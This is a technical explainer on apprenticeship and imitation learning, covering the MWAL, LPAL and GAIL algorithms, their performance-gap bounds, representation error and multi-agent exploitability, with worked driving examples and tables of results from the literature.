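The algorithm and the number of rounds stay the same, but the value of this game can be negative. In the same example, the best mixture picks the fast policy with probability 3/7 and achieves about 6.6 on each feature. This happens to beat the clumsy demonstrator, who achieves (6, 5), on both features, though by less than 1 on speed. In this framework, a demonstrator supplies a standard to beat on each feature, and a poor demonstrator may add little to what the features already encode.

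### Three drives in a simulator

Syed and Schapire compared MWAL with the projection method on a simulated three-lane highway. The collision feature was 0 during a collision and 1/2 otherwise, the off-road feature was 0 off the road and 1/2 on it, and the speed feature was 1/2, 3/4 or 1 for the three possible speeds. Their "fast" demonstrator drove at top speed and was indifferent to collisions, and their "bad" one drove slowly while trying to hit cars and leave the road.

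| Driver | Speed | Collisions per second | Off-roads per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast demonstrator | Fast | 1.1 | 0 |
| Projection method | Fast | 1.1 | 0 |
| MWAL | Fast | 0.5 | 0 |
| Bad demonstrator | Slow | 2.23 | 8.0 |
| Projection method | Slow | 2.23 | 8.0 |
| MWAL | Medium | 0 | 0 |
| MWAL with no demonstrator | Medium | 0 | 0 |

The bad demonstrator is a clear case of a positive v*. The apprentice beat this demonstrator on all three features and drove the same way it did when it had no demonstrator. Abbeel and Ng's apprentice had copied a similarly hostile driver because its features did not mark collisions as bad.

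The theorem explains less about the fast demonstrator. That demonstrator already drives at top speed, so the apprentice can't beat it on speed, and v* = 0. The theorem then guarantees only that the apprentice does about as well as the demonstrator, and a policy with 1.1 collisions per second would have satisfied it. The guarantee does explain why the apprentice didn't slow down to avoid the remaining collisions. If the true reward depended only on speed, a slower car would do worse than the demonstrator.

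Shah, Agadakos and colleagues (2025), in *Imitation Learning via Focused Satisficing*, use known signs with deep reinforcement learning and describe Syed and Schapire's method as close to their own. Their features are quantities to be kept low, such as a lunar lander's distance from the landing pad and its rate of rotation. They object that an apprentice can beat the demonstrations on average and still behave unacceptably by the standard of some of them, since a demonstrator's standards may change with skill, fatigue or the weather. In training, they therefore compare the apprentice with individual demonstrations and penalise it for every feature on which it doesn't beat the demonstration by a margin. If the penalty for a demonstration reaches zero, the apprentice's weighted sum of features is no higher than that demonstration's under any nonnegative weights. But training may not bring the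 penalty to zero, and a demonstration that is already excellent on one feature leaves little room for improvement on it.

### One linear program instead of many rounds

MWAL returns a mixture of up to T policies, which can be hard to describe or inspect. Syed, Bowling and Schapire (2008), in *Apprenticeship Learning Using Linear Programming*, found a single policy with the same guarantee. They search over occupancy measures ρ instead of policies, an approach that Abbeel and Ng had suggested. Their algorithm, LPAL, maximises a number B under these constraints:

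- for each feature i, B ≤ Σ ρ(s,a) φ_i(s,a) − μ̂_E(i);
- for each state s, Σ_a ρ(s,a) = α(s) + γ Σ_{s′,a′} ρ(s′,a′) P(s | s′,a′);
- no entry of ρ is negative.

The first constraint requires the apprentice to lead the expert by at least B on every feature, so the largest possible B is v*, apart from the error in μ̂_E. The second requires the time spent in each state s to equal the probability α(s) of starting there plus the discounted arrivals. Every ρ that satisfies the last two constraints is the occupancy measure of some policy, which takes action a in state s with probability ρ(s,a) divided by the total for s.

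This problem is a linear program, so a standard solver can handle it in one call. Syed and colleagues timed the algorithms on gridworlds, giving each the exact feature expectations of an optimal demonstrator and stopping when it reached 95% of the demonstrator's value. On a 128 by 128 grid with 64 features, LPAL took 80 seconds and the faster of two standard versions of MWAL took 308. On a 48 by 48 grid with a feature for every cell, the times were 11 and 1,402 seconds. But LPAL requires a variable for every state-action pair and an explicit table of transition probabilities, whereas MWAL can use any reinforcement learning routine as its solver.

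LPAL did worse when the demonstrators were poor. Syed and colleagues designed three drivers, each optimal on one feature and mediocre on the other two, and averaged the values of the resulting policies over 10,000 random sets of weights.

| Demonstrator's strength | Demonstrator | LPAL | MWAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | 8.25 | 8.84 | 9.83 |
| Avoiding collisions | 6.32 | 7.26 | 8.76 |
| Staying on the road | 7.49 | 8.12 | 9.74 |

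Both algorithms beat every demonstrator, but MWAL did so by a wider margin even though both have the same guarantee. The guarantee covers only the smallest lead. Several policies can share the best smallest lead while differing on the other features, and LPAL may return any of them. Syed later proved that, under certain conditions, multiplicative weights favour the policy that also has the best second-smallest lead, then the best third-smallest, and so on. He suggested that this explains MWAL's wider margin. It would also explain why the apprentice of the fast demonstrator had fewer collisions than the theorem required.

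Later work lets designers supply more than signs. Junca and Leiva (2025), in *Apprenticeship learning with prior beliefs using inverse optimization*, start from a complete guess at the demonstrator's cost function and penalise the learned cost for differing from it. They require the apprentice to do at least as well as the demonstrator under the learned cost. Without the penalty, their problem reduces to an earlier version of the game, in which the true cost is a weighted average of known functions. They note that finding those functions in advance is nontrivial.

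## Which steps of the proofs need rewards that are linear in known features?

The inequalities behind both theorems hold for any reward class. Linearity keeps the terms in those inequalities small and easy to compute. Rewriting the argument for an arbitrary class R of reward functions makes this clear.

### The proof for an arbitrary reward class

Under reward r, a policy with occupancy measure ρ has value r·ρ = Σ r(s,a) ρ(s,a). The proof needs linearity only in ρ, and this value is linear in ρ however complicated r is, because it is a sum of rewards weighted by the time spent in each state and action.

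The integral probability metric over R is the demonstrator's largest lead under any reward in the class:

D(ρ_E, ρ_π) = max_{r∈R} r·(ρ_E − ρ_π).

(The usual definition compares probability distributions and takes the absolute value. The absolute value makes no difference if R contains the negative of each of its members.)

The apprentice has only an estimate of ρ_E from the recordings, ρ̂_E. The sampling error Δ is the largest value of |r·(ρ̂_E − ρ_E)| over all rewards in R. Suppose that the apprentice finds a policy π for which D(ρ̂_E, ρ_π) is within ε_opt, the optimisation error, of the smallest achievable value. If the true reward r* belongs to R, the performance gap r*·(ρ_E − ρ_π) is at most 2Δ + ε_opt:

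1. The gap is at most D(ρ_E, ρ_π), because r* is one of the rewards in R.
2. D(ρ_E, ρ_π) ≤ D(ρ̂_E, ρ_π) + Δ, because replacing ρ_E with its estimate changes the demonstrator's value by at most Δ under any reward in R.
3. D(ρ̂_E, ρ_π) ≤ D(ρ̂_E, ρ_E) + ε_opt, because the demonstrator's policy was among the apprentice's options.
4. D(ρ̂_E, ρ_E) ≤ Δ, by the definition of Δ.

The argument follows a theorem of Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, who assume a fixed number of steps and an exact minimiser, so ε_opt is zero. They also allow a bonus for randomness, equal to β times the policy's entropy (a measure of how unpredictable its actions are). This bonus increases the bound by β times the largest possible difference in entropy between two policies. With four actions and 100 steps, that difference is 100 ln 4, or about 139, so β = 0.01 adds at most 1.4.

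Step 3 serves the same purpose as the argument about angles in the 2004 proof. It requires that the apprentice can imitate the demonstrator, but it doesn't require a policy that matches the estimate exactly. If the apprentice must choose from a restricted set of policies, the bound grows by the smallest distance D between the demonstrator and any policy in that set.

Both earlier theorems are special cases. If R contains every weighted sum of the features with a weight vector of length at most 1, D is the Euclidean distance between feature expectations, which Abbeel and Ng's algorithms reduce. If the weights must instead be nonnegative and add up to 1, D is the demonstrator's largest lead on any single feature, and its smallest achievable value is −v*. If we then compare the apprentice in step 3 with the best policy in the game instead of the demonstrator, the gap is at most 2Δ + ε_opt −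 v*, which is the form of Syed and Schapire's result.

In *Of Moments and Matching*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2021) start from the same inequality for a general class and assume a routine that solves the game to within ε per step. The gap over T steps is then at most 2εT. They also give an example in which the gap equals εT. The apprentice steps off a cliff at the start with probability ε and loses reward on every later step, while the demonstrator never falls. The bound grows with T rather than T² because D compares the demonstrator with the states the apprentice itself reaches, so ε already includes the consequences of a mistake, unlike an error rate measured only in the demonstrator's states.

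### What a list of features contributes

Linearity in known features makes it plausible that R contains the true reward, and it keeps Δ small. It also makes it easy for the adversary to find the reward that maximises the demonstrator's lead.

A designer who can list what matters in driving has reason to believe that some weighted sum of those items is close to the true reward. The features can be complicated functions of the state. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour allow hand-designed terms or the outputs of a pretrained model. But the features have to be fixed in advance, because the usual calculation of Δ doesn't cover features chosen to fit the same recordings.

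The sampling error stays small because the recordings only have to determine k averages, and the errors in those averages bound Δ for all of the infinitely many rewards in the class. For weights of limited length, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour bound Δ by a quantity whose main term is proportional to √(V/n), where n is the number of recordings and V is the sum of the variances of the features' totals across recordings. Learning from a driver who drives much the same way on every trip therefore takes fewer recordings than a worst-case count suggests.

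The adversary's problem is easy because the amount by which the demonstrator outperforms the learner is a linear function of the weights. As in the earlier algorithms, the worst weights follow directly from the mismatch in feature expectations.

Other classes can do some of these jobs:

| Reward class | Rewards it contains | Sampling error | Adversary's problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sums of k listed features | Those that the list can express | Depends on k averages | Compare k averages |
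| Kernel class | Those that the kernel can express within a size limit | Shrinks at a rate independent of dimension | Closed formula |
| Lipschitz functions | All with a limited slope | Shrinks more slowly in high dimensions | Linear program |
| All bounded functions | All within the bound | May never shrink | Take the sign of the difference |

The class of all bounded functions contains the true reward if the bound is high enough, but recordings may provide no useful information about it. Suppose that the state includes the exact positions of all the cars, so that no state ever occurs twice. One function in the class is 1 in every recorded state and −1 everywhere else. Its average over the recordings is 1, while its true average for the demonstrator is −1. With a discount of 0.9, Δ is therefore 20, the largest possible value, no matter how many recordings there are. This distance is called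 total variation, and *On integral probability metrics, φ-divergences and binary classification* (2009) notes that the usual estimate of it need not converge to the true value.

Lipschitz functions avoid this problem because they must give nearby states similar rewards. The distance D is then the Wasserstein distance. To find the worst reward, the adversary solves a linear program with one variable for each sampled point and constraints for every pair of points, so 10,000 points give about 50 million pairs. The sampling error goes to zero as the number of samples grows, but *Methods for Quantifying Dataset Similarity* (2023) notes that a useful estimate requires more samples in higher dimensions.

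A kernel measures the similarity of two points, and a kernel class contains weighted sums of such similarities, with a limit on their overall size. The adversary's best reward at a point is proportional to the point's average similarity to the demonstrator's samples minus its average similarity to the apprentice's. This class keeps both the sampling error and the adversary's problem manageable without a list of features. But its rewards are still linear in a set of features, which may be infinite, and someone has to choose a kernel that suits the true reward. Neural networks, which GAIL uses, can represent a wider range of rewards but offer no comparable way to find the adversary's best one.

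### When the true reward lies outside the class

The representation error ε_R is the largest difference, over states, between the true reward r* and the nearest reward r in the class. Splitting the true reward into r and the remainder gives

r*·(ρ_E − ρ_π) = r·(ρ_E − ρ_π) + (r* − r)·(ρ_E − ρ_π).

The first term is at most 2Δ + ε_opt, as before. The remainder changes each policy's value by at most ε_R/(1−γ), and it may raise the demonstrator's value while lowering the apprentice's. The full bound is therefore

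performance gap ≤ 2Δ + ε_opt + 2ε_R/(1−γ).

Abbeel and Ng remarked without proof that when the reward is linear in the features only up to an error ε_R, performance degrades gracefully, by an amount of order ε_R. The constant in that bound includes the effective horizon, 1/(1−γ), which Syed and Schapire made explicit in the term 2ε_R/(1−γ). At a discount of 0.99, a representation error of 0.01 can reduce the policy's value by 2. "Gracefully" is still a fair description, because that is 1% of the range of possible values, which runs from −100 to 100 when rewards lie between −1 and 1.

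The earlier cyclist example shows that the term can be exact. The true reward deducts 0.5 for every step spent too close to a cyclist, but no feature on the list records this. An apprentice that matches every listed feature can therefore still lose 5 points at a discount factor of 0.9.

If the list includes a constant feature, which is 1 in every state, the nearest reward in the class replaces the missing deduction with a constant −0.25. This reward is 0.25 too low when the car leaves enough room and 0.25 too high when it doesn't. No choice of weights gives a smaller maximum error, because two states with the same listed features get the same reward in the class, while their true rewards can differ by 0.5. So ε_R = 0.25, and the bound is 2 × 0.25 × 10 = 5, which equals the loss in the example.

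Without a constant feature, ε_R can be as large as 0.5, and the bound rises to 10. A constant adds the same amount to every policy's value, so designers can include one to tighten the bound without changing how any two policies compare. The driving example already had one in effect, because "keeps a safe distance" and "tailgates" always added up to 1.

Haug, Tschiatschek and Singla (2018), in *Teaching Inverse Reinforcement Learners via Features and Demonstrations*, instead measure the mismatch by "teaching risk", the most the true reward can change when the features change by one unit in a way the apprentice cannot see. If the apprentice lacks some features, the teaching risk is the length of the vector of their reward weights, which is 0.5 in the example. When two policies match on everything the apprentice can see, the gap is at most the teaching risk times the distance between their full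 feature expectations. In the example this bound is 0.5 × 10 = 5, which again equals the actual gap.

### Why demonstrations do not reveal the representation error

More recordings reduce Δ but leave ε_R unchanged. They don't measure ε_R either, because they contain states and actions but not rewards. A driver who values cyclists' safety and one who leaves them room out of habit can produce identical recordings, yet the list of features may be complete for the second driver. The theorems don't assume that the demonstrator is good at maximising the true reward, so any behaviour is compatible with any reward.

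If the demonstrator is optimal, an apprentice can sometimes detect that its features are incomplete. Haug and colleagues prove that if the teaching risk is above zero, a policy that is optimal for the true reward is suboptimal under every nonzero reward the apprentice can express. An apprentice that can't find weights to explain the demonstrations would then have a warning that something is missing, although a mistake by the demonstrator would look the same. However, the proof assumes that the set of achievable feature expectations has a smooth boundary. With finitely many states and actions, the set has corners, and the warning may not appear. For example, a driver who always keeps a safe distance and leaves cyclists room is optimal under a reward for safe distance alone, so an apprentice whose only feature is safe distance would get no warning.

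Haug and colleagues also give an example in which optimal demonstrations are not the best ones to learn from. Five cells form a row, with rewards rising from −1 at the left end to 1 at the right, and the apprentice only observes whether it is in the middle cell. The optimal policy goes right and moves back and forth between the last two cells. The worst policy goes left and does the same at the other end. Both spend equal time in the middle cell, so an apprentice that perfectly matches the optimal policy's time there may learn the worst policy. A teacher who moves back and forth between the middle cell and its right-hand neighbour gives up some reward, but an apprentice that learns the mirror image of this policy does much less harm.

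Their remedy is for the teacher to reveal more features, starting with those that most reduce the teaching risk. The teacher must know both the true reward and what the apprentice can observe. In practice, a designer would need to get some information of this kind from outside the recordings, such as from people who watch the apprentice and object to what it does.

### Features on the wrong scale

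A feature recorded on too small a scale can also put the true reward outside the class, as with the tailgating weight of −5 in the first section. In *Apprenticeship Learning using Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Gradient Methods*, Neu and Szepesvári show how much this can matter. Two features have equal true weights of about 0.71, which gives a weight vector of length 1. The apprentice matches the demonstrator on the second feature and falls short by ε on the first, where the demonstrator has 0. (The paper prints the apprentice's second entry as 0, but its formulas require the demonstrator's value.)

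Suppose the demonstrator's feature expectations are (0, 10) and the apprentice's are (−1, 10). Their values are about 7.1 and 6.4, so the apprentice achieves 90% of the demonstrator's value. If the first feature should have been on a scale 20 times as large, the demonstrator's value is still about 7.1, but the apprentice's is about −7.1. As the error in scale grows, the ratio of the two values falls without limit, even though the distance the algorithm measures remains 1.

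This doesn't contradict the theorem, because the rescaled reward exceeds the theorem's limit on the weights. If the weight vector's length is instead limited to B, the gap is at most Bε. Haug and colleagues similarly adjust their bound, dividing the mismatch by the smallest factor by which the apprentice's features scale a difference the apprentice can see. If the apprentice records one feature at a tenth of its true scale, a measured mismatch of ε guarantees only a bound of 10ε. When the match is exact, ε is zero and scale doesn't affect the bound.

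Neu and Szepesvári also tested the max-margin algorithm on small gridworlds, scoring it by how far the learned action probabilities differed from the demonstrator's. The average error was 0.047 with the original features. Combining the features through a random invertible matrix, which still lets some weights give the true reward, raised the error to 0.070, a small change given the variation between runs. Adding random noise to the features raised it to 0.247. Their own method adjusts a reward until the resulting policy resembles the demonstrator's, and its error rose from 0.005 to 0.016 with noise. The score favours their method because it optimises how well the apprentice copies actions, and Abbeel and Ng's does not. Neu and Szepesvári also give no comparable bound on the performance gap.

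### The same environment and the same other agents

The general bound, like the match in feature expectations, holds only while the transition probabilities stay the same, so it no longer applies if the roads become icy after training. In a model with a single apprentice, the transition probabilities also describe how other drivers respond to each move, so the bound holds only if they keep responding the same way. But drivers who notice that an automated car always yields may start to cut in front of it.

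*Matching Multiple Experts* (Bergerault, Cevher and Mehr, 2026) studies this problem in games where several apprentices imitate several demonstrators, each with its own reward. The demonstrators are in a Nash equilibrium, so none of them could gain by changing policy alone. The paper distinguishes the value gap from the Nash gap. The value gap is the largest performance gap of any player when everyone follows the learned policies. The Nash gap measures how exploitable those policies are, as the most that any one player could gain by abandoning its learned policy while the others keep theirs.

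If the normalised occupancy measures differ by ε_ρ in total and rewards lie between −1 and 1, the value gap is still at most ε_ρ/(1−γ). The Nash gap has no such general bound, and can grow in proportion to the effective horizon, which is as fast as any gap can grow, even when the occupancy measures match exactly.

An apprentice can match the demonstrations exactly without learning what to do in states the demonstrators never visit. For example, if all drivers would block anyone trying to jump a queue, nobody tries. The recordings then contain no attempts, and an apprentice can match them perfectly without learning to block. Its performance gap is zero as long as nobody tries to jump the queue, but anyone who tries will succeed. This can't happen if the demonstrators visit every state, because the occupancy measure then determines the whole policy and an exact match has a Nash gap of zero.

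Visiting every state isn't enough if the apprentices match only the time the demonstrators spend in each state, not their actions. Bergerault and colleagues construct a two-player game with three states in which the demonstrators earn an average of 2/3 per step. The learned policies visit each state as often as the demonstrators do but earn −1 per step. With a discount factor of 0.9, the gap in total discounted reward is about 16.7, even if no one exploits the apprentices. Matching state visits guarantees equal reward only when rewards depend on the state alone, and in this game they depend on actions.

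It is also hard to calculate how exploitable an approximate match might be. Bergerault and colleagues prove that, even for a fully known game, computing the smallest Nash gap compatible with a given matching error is PPAD-hard. This means it is at least as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium in general, a problem with no known efficient algorithm.

They do obtain a useful bound when each demonstrator's policy is a dominant strategy, one that is best no matter what the others do. With n players, the Nash gap is then at most 2nε/(1−γ)², where ε is the largest average difference between any player's learned and demonstrated action probabilities. For two players, an ε of 0.01 and a discount of 0.9, this is 4, compared with a maximum possible gap of 20. At a discount of 0.99, the bound is 400, which is above the maximum of 200 and so guarantees nothing. Many driving habits also aren't dominant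 strategies, such as keeping to the right, which is best only where other drivers do the same.

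## How does GAIL replace the list of features with a neural network?

GAIL (generative adversarial imitation learning) replaces the weighted sum of listed features with a neural network that learns to tell the apprentice's behaviour from the demonstrator's. It builds on a method from earlier in 2016 that used a neural network for the policy but still relied on a feature list.

### Neural-network policies with linear rewards

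The earlier algorithms need either a near-optimal solver in every round or, like LPAL, a variable for every state-action pair. Neither approach is practical for a robot whose state consists of hundreds of continuous measurements. Ho, Gupta and Ermon (2016), in *Model-Free Imitation Learning with Policy Optimization*, kept the linear reward classes and changed how the apprentice improves its policy:

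1. Run the current policy and record what it does.
2. Find the reward in the class under which the demonstrator's lead is largest. If the weight vector can have a length of at most 1, the worst weights are μ_E − μ(π) divided by its length.
3. Adjust the network's parameters slightly to raise the policy's value under that reward, and go back to step 1.

The apprentice never has to solve a whole reinforcement learning problem. It can instead take a small step, because a slight change in the policy changes the demonstrator's largest lead at the same rate as the demonstrator's lead under the current worst reward. Estimates of this rate from recordings are noisy, so Ho and colleagues used trust region policy optimisation (TRPO), which limits how much each step can change the policy's action probabilities.

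The guarantee is weaker because gradient steps may stop at a local optimum, where no small change improves the policy but a very different policy would do better. On 64 by 64 gridworlds, Ho and colleagues found that their simpler variant reached at least 98% of the performance of LPAL, which finds the global optimum. But that test used exact gradients and a table of action probabilities, so it is only weak evidence about large networks.

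Ho and colleagues also trained a network to drive on a simulated highway from 610 sensor readings, using human demonstrations and a list of quadratic features. The network matched the human driving styles only roughly. The human tailgater spent 99.5 seconds behind other cars, while the network spent 71.4. The evasive human averaged 149.5 km/h, while the network averaged 110.4. They ended by suggesting a much larger class of costs that could distinguish any two occupancy measures, which would make exact imitation possible.

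### Inverse reinforcement learning as matching

Ho and Ermon removed the feature list by asking which policy an apprentice ends up with if it infers a cost from the demonstrations and then optimises that cost. (A cost is a reward with its sign reversed.) Their version of inverse reinforcement learning picks the cost function c that maximises

−ψ(c) + min_π [c·ρ_π − H(π)] − c·ρ_E.

The middle term is the minimum, over all policies, of the expected cost minus the policy's entropy H(π). Maximising the whole expression gives a cost function under which the demonstrator has a low expected cost compared with the best alternative policy. The regulariser ψ is a convex function that assigns a penalty to each cost function, and an infinite penalty rules a cost function out.

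Reinforcement learning then finds the policy that minimises c·ρ_π − H(π) for the chosen cost. Ho and Ermon proved that the two stages together produce the policy that minimises

ψ*(ρ_π − ρ_E) − H(π), where ψ*(x) = max_c [c·x − ψ(c)].

The function ψ* is the convex conjugate of ψ. It measures the mismatch between the two occupancy measures as the largest value, over all cost functions c, of the apprentice's cost minus the demonstrator's cost minus the penalty ψ(c).

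The proof treats the two stages as a game between the apprentice and a player who chooses the cost. In inverse reinforcement learning, the cost player moves first. The payoff is convex in ρ_π and concave in c, so by a minimax theorem the apprentice can move first without changing the value of the game, much as in Syed and Schapire's argument. When the cost player then gives its best reply, the payoff becomes the expression above.

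The entropy bonus gives each cost function exactly one optimal policy. Without it, tailgating on four steps out of ten, as the driver does, is optimal only if both features have the same cost. Constant tailgating is then optimal too, so reinforcement learning could return either policy. With the bonus, a suitable difference in cost between the features makes the 6:4 mixture the only optimal policy.

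In this view, the cost function is a set of Lagrange multipliers that make a policy matching the expert optimal. A learner that needs only the policy can therefore try to match the expert directly. *Optimal Transport Meets Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey, still starts from this result, because choosing ψ* means choosing how to measure the mismatch between the learner and the expert.

### Three regularisers

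| Regulariser | Costs it allows | Mismatch that the apprentice minimises |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | All, with no preference among them | Zero for an exact match, infinite otherwise |
| Zero inside a linear class, infinite outside | Weighted sums of listed features | Demonstrator's largest lead over the class |
| ψ_GA | All negative functions, with a penalty | Jensen–Shannon divergence |

With a constant regulariser, the apprentice must match ρ_E exactly, because the cost player can assign an unlimited cost to any state-action pair where the apprentice differs from ρ_E. This would be ideal if the apprentice knew ρ_E, but it has only a few recordings. In a large environment, these leave nearly all state-action pairs unvisited, and matching the recordings exactly would prevent the apprentice from ever visiting those pairs.

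The regulariser in the middle row recovers the older methods, with an entropy bonus added. Limiting the length of the weight vector gives the 2004 mismatch, and requiring nonnegative weights that sum to 1 gives the 2007 mismatch.

Ho and Ermon say that these linear classes scale to large environments, but that a policy derived from a linear cost won't imitate the demonstrator if no linear cost explains the behaviour well. They wanted a regulariser that allows almost any cost and still leads to a practical algorithm.

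Their proposal, ψ_GA, requires the cost to be negative everywhere. This excludes little, because subtracting a constant makes any bounded cost negative without changing how policies compare. The penalty is an average over the demonstrator's state-action pairs:

ψ_GA(c) = Σ ρ_E(s,a) g(c(s,a)), where g(x) = −x − log(1 − e^x).

The function g is smallest at a cost of about −0.69 and rises to infinity as the cost approaches zero, so the penalty discourages cost functions that assign high costs to the demonstrator's behaviour. Unlike a fixed list of features, the penalty adapts to the demonstrations.

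The odd formula for g makes sense once it goes into the conjugate. The −x in g cancels the term −ρ_E c, which leaves

max_c Σ [ρ_π c + ρ_E log(1 − e^c)].

Writing D for e^c, a number between 0 and 1, turns this into

max_D Σ [ρ_π log D + ρ_E log(1 − D)].

This is the standard score for a classifier, or discriminator, that estimates the probability D(s,a) that a state-action pair came from the apprentice. The best cost function is therefore the logarithm of the best discriminator. For each pair, the best value of D is ρ_π/(ρ_π + ρ_E), the apprentice's share of the total time that the apprentice and the expert spend on that pair.

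Substituting that value gives the Jensen–Shannon divergence, up to a scale factor and a constant. Let p_π and p_E be the occupancy measures multiplied by 1−γ, so that each adds up to 1, and let m be their average. Then

D_JS = ½ KL(p_π, m) + ½ KL(p_E, m),

where KL is the relative entropy from the analysis of MWAL. The divergence is 0 if the two distributions are the same and log 2, about 0.69, if they don't overlap at all. (Ho and Ermon leave out the factors of ½ and the rescaling by 1−γ, which doesn't affect which policy is best.)

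Using a different classification loss in the same construction gives a different divergence. *On Discovering Algorithms for Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2025) treats GAIL as the member of this family of methods that uses the Jensen–Shannon divergence.

### The algorithm

GAIL uses one neural network for the policy and another for the discriminator. The name comes from generative adversarial networks, in which one network produces images and another tries to tell them from real ones. Both of GAIL's networks start with random parameters, and each round goes as follows:

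1. Run the current policy in the environment and record its state-action pairs.
2. Take a gradient step on the discriminator to raise the average of log D over the apprentice's pairs plus the average of log(1 − D) over the demonstrator's.
3. Treat log D(s,a) as the cost of each pair, and add up the discounted costs that followed it in the recording.
4. Take a TRPO step that makes actions with low total cost more likely. An entropy bonus is optional.

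In the driving example, suppose the occupancies for keeping a distance and tailgating are (6, 4) for the demonstrator and (5, 5) for the apprentice. The optimal D is then 5/11 for keeping a distance and 5/9 for tailgating. The reward, −log D, is 0.79 for keeping a distance and 0.59 for tailgating, so the apprentice starts to drive more carefully. If it overshoots to (8, 2), the rewards change to 0.56 and 1.10, and tailgating has the higher reward. When the apprentice matches the demonstrator at (6, 4), both rewards are 0.69.

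MWAL also alternates between a reward and a policy, but its solver finds a nearly optimal policy for each reward. In GAIL, each network takes only a small step before the other changes. GAIL also returns the last policy instead of a mixture of all the policies it trained, so MWAL's average-regret argument doesn't directly apply, and convergence needs a separate proof.

GAIL does not need to know the transition probabilities, but it has to interact with the environment a great deal. For a simulated humanoid, Ho and Ermon trained it for 1,500 rounds of 50,000 state-action pairs each, or 75 million pairs in total, while the smallest set of demonstrations for that task contained about 4,000 pairs. They estimated that GAIL needed about as much interaction as it had taken to train the demonstrator from the true reward, and suggested starting from a policy trained by behavioural cloning to save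 time.

### A bound for every bounded reward

If the discriminator is optimal, a small Jensen–Shannon divergence limits the performance gap under any bounded reward. Xu, Li and Yu (2019), in *On Value Discrepancy of Imitation Learning*, proved that for rewards between −R_max and R_max,

performance gap ≤ (2√2 R_max/(1−γ)) √D_JS.

The proof has two steps. First, no reward exceeds R_max in size, so the gap is at most 2R_max/(1−γ) times the total variation distance, defined here as half the sum of the absolute differences between p_E and p_π. Second, this distance is at most √(2D_JS) by Pinsker's inequality, a standard bound on total variation in terms of relative entropy.

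With R_max = 1, a discount of 0.99 and a divergence of 0.01, the bound is 2√2 × 100 × 0.1, or about 28, and no policy's value can exceed 100. That is large for such a small divergence, but the bound can be nearly exact. Suppose the demonstrator spends 57% of its discounted time in a state with reward 1 and 43% in a state with reward −1, and the apprentice does the reverse. Their values are 14 and −14, a difference of 28, yet the divergence is only about 0.01. Given equal numbers of pairs from each, even the best discriminator classifies only 57% correctly.

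The square root makes small gaps hard to guarantee. Halving the bound requires cutting the divergence to a quarter, and lowering the bound to 1 requires a divergence of about 0.0000125. In the 2004 theorem, the bound is proportional to the distance between feature expectations, so halving that distance halves the bound.

In exchange, the designer no longer has to guess which features the reward depends on. An optimal discriminator would detect that the apprentice in the earlier example drives too close to cyclists, if the state includes the cyclists' positions. If it doesn't, the true reward is not a function of the state and action, and the theorem doesn't apply.

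The theorem also assumes that the discriminator is trained on the true occupancy measures. In practice, the discriminator is a network of limited size trained on a finite number of recordings, so a low divergence on the samples does not guarantee a low true divergence.

Xu, Li and Yu (2020), in *Error Bounds of Imitating Policies and Environments*, extended the bound to several other divergences and compared it with a bound for behavioural cloning that grows with the square of the effective horizon. They caution that this does not make GAIL better overall. The two bounds depend on different errors. Cloning's error covers only the actions taken in the demonstrator's states, and supervised learning can reduce it without any interaction. GAIL's error covers the whole occupancy measure, which the apprentice can match only by acting and observing which states it reaches. In their experiments with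 three recordings per task, cloning fell behind GAIL as the effective horizon grew, but with many recordings cloning was competitive.

### No promised improvement on a poor demonstrator

Like Abbeel and Ng's apprentice, an ideal GAIL apprentice reproduces its demonstrator's faults. Full matching rules out the guaranteed improvement that the 2007 game can offer. Syed and colleagues considered a list with a separate feature for every state-action pair and remarked that the apprentice then knows essentially nothing about which policies are better. The entries of every occupancy measure add up to 1/(1−γ), so an apprentice that spends more time than the demonstrator on one pair must spend less on another. Some reward in the class is positive only for that second pair. Any apprentice that doesn't copy the demonstrator exactly therefore does worse under some reward, so the guaranteed lead v* is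 0.

GAIL's v* cannot be positive because its reward class is too large, not because it uses a neural network. A regulariser that excluded every cost with the wrong sign on tailgating would allow a positive v*, as the regulariser for the 2007 class does, but someone would have to specify the correct signs.

### The 2016 experiments

Ho and Ermon tested GAIL on nine control tasks, from balancing a pole on a cart to making a simulated humanoid run. They trained the demonstrators with TRPO on each task's true reward, then hid that reward from the apprentices. Each recording had about 50 state-action pairs. They compared GAIL with behavioural cloning and with the method of Ho and colleagues, using each of its two linear classes. All the apprentices had policy networks of the same size, and GAIL and the two linear methods had the same amount of interaction with the environment.

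The table gives the average total reward on five of the harder tasks, with the smallest set of recordings in each case.

| Task (recordings) | Random policy | Demonstrator | Cloning | Feature matching | Game-theoretic class | GAIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah (4) | −282 | 4,463 | −494 | 734 | 1,008 | 4,516 |
| Hopper (4) | 14 | 3,571 | 51 | 3,572 | 3,065 | 3,614 |
| Walker (4) | 1 | 6,717 | 32 | 3,648 | 4,946 | 4,878 |
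| Ant (4) | −70 | 4,228 | 1,612 | −2,053 | −5,744 | 3,187 |
| Humanoid (80) | 123 | 9,575 | 1,397 | 5,093 | 5,096 | 10,201 |

GAIL came close to the demonstrator's reward on three of the five tasks and reached over 70% of it on the other two. The linear methods' results varied much more. Feature matching equalled the demonstrator on Hopper, so a linear class can be good enough, but on the humanoid both linear methods' rewards stayed between 5,000 and 5,500 even with 240 recordings.

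On Ant, a four-legged robot, both did far worse than a policy that acts at random. Feature matching's reward fell from −2,053 with 4 recordings to −5,122 with 25, so a shortage of recordings is unlikely to explain the failure. Either the features failed to capture the true reward or training failed to match them. The final rewards alone don't show which, and a better list of features might have changed the result.

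The three classic tasks were easier. With a single recording of the cart and pole, GAIL and both linear methods reached the maximum score of 200, while cloning averaged 72. Ho and Ermon write that GAIL always beat the other methods on these tasks, but their detailed results show small exceptions. On Mountain Car, for example, feature matching was slightly ahead with 1, 4 and 10 recordings.

Cloning did better than GAIL on Reacher, where a two-jointed arm has to touch a target. The demonstrator scored −4.1 and a random policy −43.2. With four recordings, cloning scored −11.0 and GAIL −67.2, worse than random. A small entropy bonus raised GAIL's score to −32.4. With 18 recordings, cloning reached −4.8 and the best version of GAIL −5.0.

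For the five tasks in the table, each score comes from 50 runs of a single trained policy, so small differences mean little. Cloning on Walker, for example, scored 5,947 with 11 recordings but only 1,599 with 25. The form of GAIL's reward may also have raised its scores on some tasks. The reward −log D is always positive, so every additional step adds to the total, and in Hopper, Walker and Ant a fall ends the run. The reward therefore favors staying upright even before the apprentice has learned anything from the demonstrations.

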